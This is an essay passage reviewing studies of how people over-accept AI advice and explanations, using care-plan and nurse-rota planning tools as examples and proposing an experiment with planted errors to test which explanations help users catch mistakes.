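A more recent experiment found the same tendency to agree. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. The researchers made 30 per cent of the facts wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

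The groups' average accuracy was 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 per cent, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. But the share of facts they accepted varied widely, at 71.5, 64.7 and 86.5 per cent. Together, these averages give a rough estimate of how often each group accepted right and wrong facts.

| What people saw | Right facts accepted | Wrong facts caught | d′ | Seconds per correct judgement |
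|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 2.0 | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 1.9 | 33.0 |
| Model-written explanation | 98% | 40% | 1.8 | 25.4 |

People who saw the explanation missed most of the errors, yet they were as confident as everyone else. d′, which measures how well people tell right choices from wrong ones, hardly differs between the groups, so the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept a choice, right or wrong, as in the invented case.

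Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify each fact, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a second AI would check the facts and explain whether it thought they were correct. The model sometimes objected to a wrong fact anyway. People might have caught more errors if the instruction had been more neutral. But a planning tool that can only justify its own plan is much like that model.

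Showing people more than one answer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested members of the public on questions about expert knowledge, long texts and deception. On 122 questions where the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident, people alone got 28.4 per cent right. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3 per cent right, just above the 37.7 per cent the model got alone.

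People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did no worse on the model's mistakes than they had without help. Because the model got most of the questions wrong, the smaller gain still accounts for about a third of the total improvement. It is safer to conclude that people took right answers from the model but got little, if any, help in rejecting wrong ones. They also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

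The most encouraging result comes from fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues. They focused on 280 sentences their program was unsure about, and varied how much of its work people could see. When the program was right, showing search results with selected quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent. When it was wrong, this evidence did no harm, with accuracy at 64.0 per cent compared with 61.5 without help. Adding the program's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the program was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

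In both fact-checking studies, people did best at resisting errors when they saw the source material and had to reach the verdict themselves.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

People may accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward. Suppose one plan in five is wrong, and accepting a wrong plan wastes an hour of the coordinator's time. A check that catches every mistake saves her 12 minutes per plan on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than that. An explanation that cuts the check from 20 minutes to 5 makes it worthwhile, but an explanation that itself takes 20 minutes to work through does not.

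The researchers tested this with mazes. People had to find the true exit among four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI suggested. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, which were hard work to solve alone. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were slower to follow and worked no better than no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer.

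These explanations were unusual because every wrong answer came with a visible fault. If someone mistypes the budget in a planning tool, though, every step of the explanation can follow correctly from the wrong figure.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from earlier studies that compared people and AI working together with either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when the AI gave advice without explanations. The match is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

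They also point out that accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision. If only one plan in a thousand were wrong, checking would save the coordinator less than 4 seconds per plan on average, so it would make sense to accept the plans unchecked, even though she would eventually accept a wrong one. Overreliance figures from an experiment where the tool often made mistakes therefore don't show that people would be foolish to trust a much better tool.

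### Which answers about a plan can a user check?

Planning looks like a good case for explanations because checking one is much faster than doing the task by hand. A ward manager may need hours to draw up a rota, but only seconds to confirm that her suggestion would have a nurse working a night shift and then the next morning. Anyone can check that 11 hours of physiotherapy at £40 an hour cost £440, which is more than £400.

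If the daughter names a complete plan, such as 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy, she can check the tool's answer by adding up the cost (£400) and the score (84). If she names only the 8 hours of physiotherapy, she can't use the same sums to confirm that the tool chose the best plan with 8 hours. To check that for a large model, she would need to run the solver again or, preferably, use a different one.

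Checking that no better plan exists is harder than checking that a plan works. Fok and Weld give the example of a maze. A drawn path is enough to show that someone can reach an exit, but they expect a path to one exit to be little help in judging which of three exits is nearest, because people would need to see the shortest path to each. They haven't tested this prediction, but the same reasoning applies to a tool that presents one plan as the best.

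The care plan happens to have a short proof that no permitted plan can score more than 88 points. The proof uses the plan's shadow prices, which value money and staff time in points. At those prices, neither kind of care adds more points than the money and staff time it uses are worth, and the full £400 and 14 hours are worth 88 points.

This shortcut fails when physiotherapy comes in blocks of 4 hours. The sum still gives a ceiling of 88, but the best permitted plan scores only 84. To prove that, someone has to work out the best plans with 0, 4 and 8 hours of physiotherapy, which score 70, 82 and 84. A person can check three cases, but a rota has far too many, so its users have to trust the solver.

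All these checks compare the answer with the decision model, so they can't catch a wrong budget. To find that error, the daughter has to compare the £400 with her letter from the council. A tool could make this easier by showing where each figure came from and when somebody entered it. This would be similar to the approach that worked for Jain and colleagues, who showed people the evidence and let them decide.

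### Asking people to think first

Some designs try to make people form their own view before they see the tool's. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise an earlier study that did this by, for example, making people wait for the AI's explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones, so at least part of the effect was that they became less willing to accept suggestions in general. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a design by user satisfaction.

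Committing to an answer first is not enough protection, since people in the diabetes study did so and still dropped nearly half of their right answers after bad advice. Everyone in the study answered first, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse otherwise. The study also had only 18 people for each of the six kinds of support it tested, and its results are hard to use because it lists visual explanations both among the designs that significantly improved accuracy and among those that didn't.

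Asking for the user's own choice first also gives a planning tool the specific alternative it needs to answer a why-not question. If the daughter enters 4 hours of home care and 8 of physiotherapy before seeing the tool's plan, the tool can compare her plan with its own without waiting for her to ask. Nobody can sketch a whole hospital rota this way, but a ward manager could enter two or three things she expects, such as who will cover Sunday night.

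Another approach is to give evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Fok and Weld describe this as evaluative AI, which leaves the decision to the user. They expect it to keep people thinking but require more effort.

The results are mixed. Jain and colleagues showed people one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This prevented overreliance, but even when the program was right, people did no better than they did without help. They may have ignored both arguments. Bansal and colleagues explained the AI's second choice as well as its first whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its doubtful answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, possibly because after rejecting an answer they still had to find the right one themselves.

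That difficulty may be smaller in planning. A coordinator who notices that a plan ignores the physiotherapist's leave can add the missing rule and have the solver work out a new plan, rather than doing it herself. A tool could therefore show two or three good plans in random order, with the hours each one gains and loses, and reveal which one scored highest only after she has chosen. This would also make it harder for her to settle on the first plan just because it came first.

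### A test for planning tools

Researchers could test this directly by planting mistakes and asking people who already use such tools to find them. Ward managers, for example, could each judge 20 rotas based on past rotas from wards like their own, without affecting real patients. Five of the rotas would each contain a different kind of mistake, such as a wrong limit or a search that stopped early. The managers would have the contracts, leave dates and staffing priorities they need to recognise the mistakes, but wouldn't know how many there were.

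The researchers would assign managers at random to four groups:

- **Rota only:** the tool's rota, with no explanation.
- **Alternatives only:** the rota and two other good rotas. Managers can also ask for a change and see the rota that results, but the tool gives no reasons.
- **Alternatives with reasons:** the same, plus the limits with their slack, the trade-offs, and the rules that block a request.
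- **Alternatives with empty praise:** the same alternatives, plus fluent text that recommends the tool's rota but contains no facts.

If managers catch more mistakes when shown reasons than when shown only the alternatives, the reasons themselves are useful, which the robot-route study couldn't show. The group shown empty praise would show how much good wording alone makes people more likely to agree.

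Managers would accept or reject each rota and say what was wrong. A rejection should count as a caught mistake only if the manager identifies the planted fault, because someone who rejected every rota would otherwise be credited with catching every mistake. The researchers would report acceptance of right and wrong rotas separately, along with d′ and the results for each kind of mistake. They should include every manager assigned to a group, even those who never open an explanation.

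Explanations also take time to read, and a manager without them could use that time to check the rota. Every group should therefore have the same total time and be free to divide it between rotas. The number of mistakes each group catches would then reflect the time spent reading.

Suppose reasons raised the share of mistakes caught from 40 to 60 per cent. Each group would need about 97 verdicts on faulty rotas to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. If each manager gave five independent verdicts, 20 managers per group would be enough. But one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so about 35 per group would be safer, or 140 in all. Each group would need about 97 managers to detect the same difference for a single kind of mistake. One hospital trust may not have enough managers for that, so several would have to take part.

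A quarter of the rotas would be faulty, far more than anyone should expect from a working tool, and people may look less carefully when mistakes are rare. A second session could include one faulty rota in 20, but it would need many more verdicts.

The researchers should also repeat the test after the managers have used the tool for some months. When Jain and colleagues retested their fact-checkers, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. On sentences where the program's confidence was low, the selected evidence no longer helped, and seeing the program's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate than they were without help.
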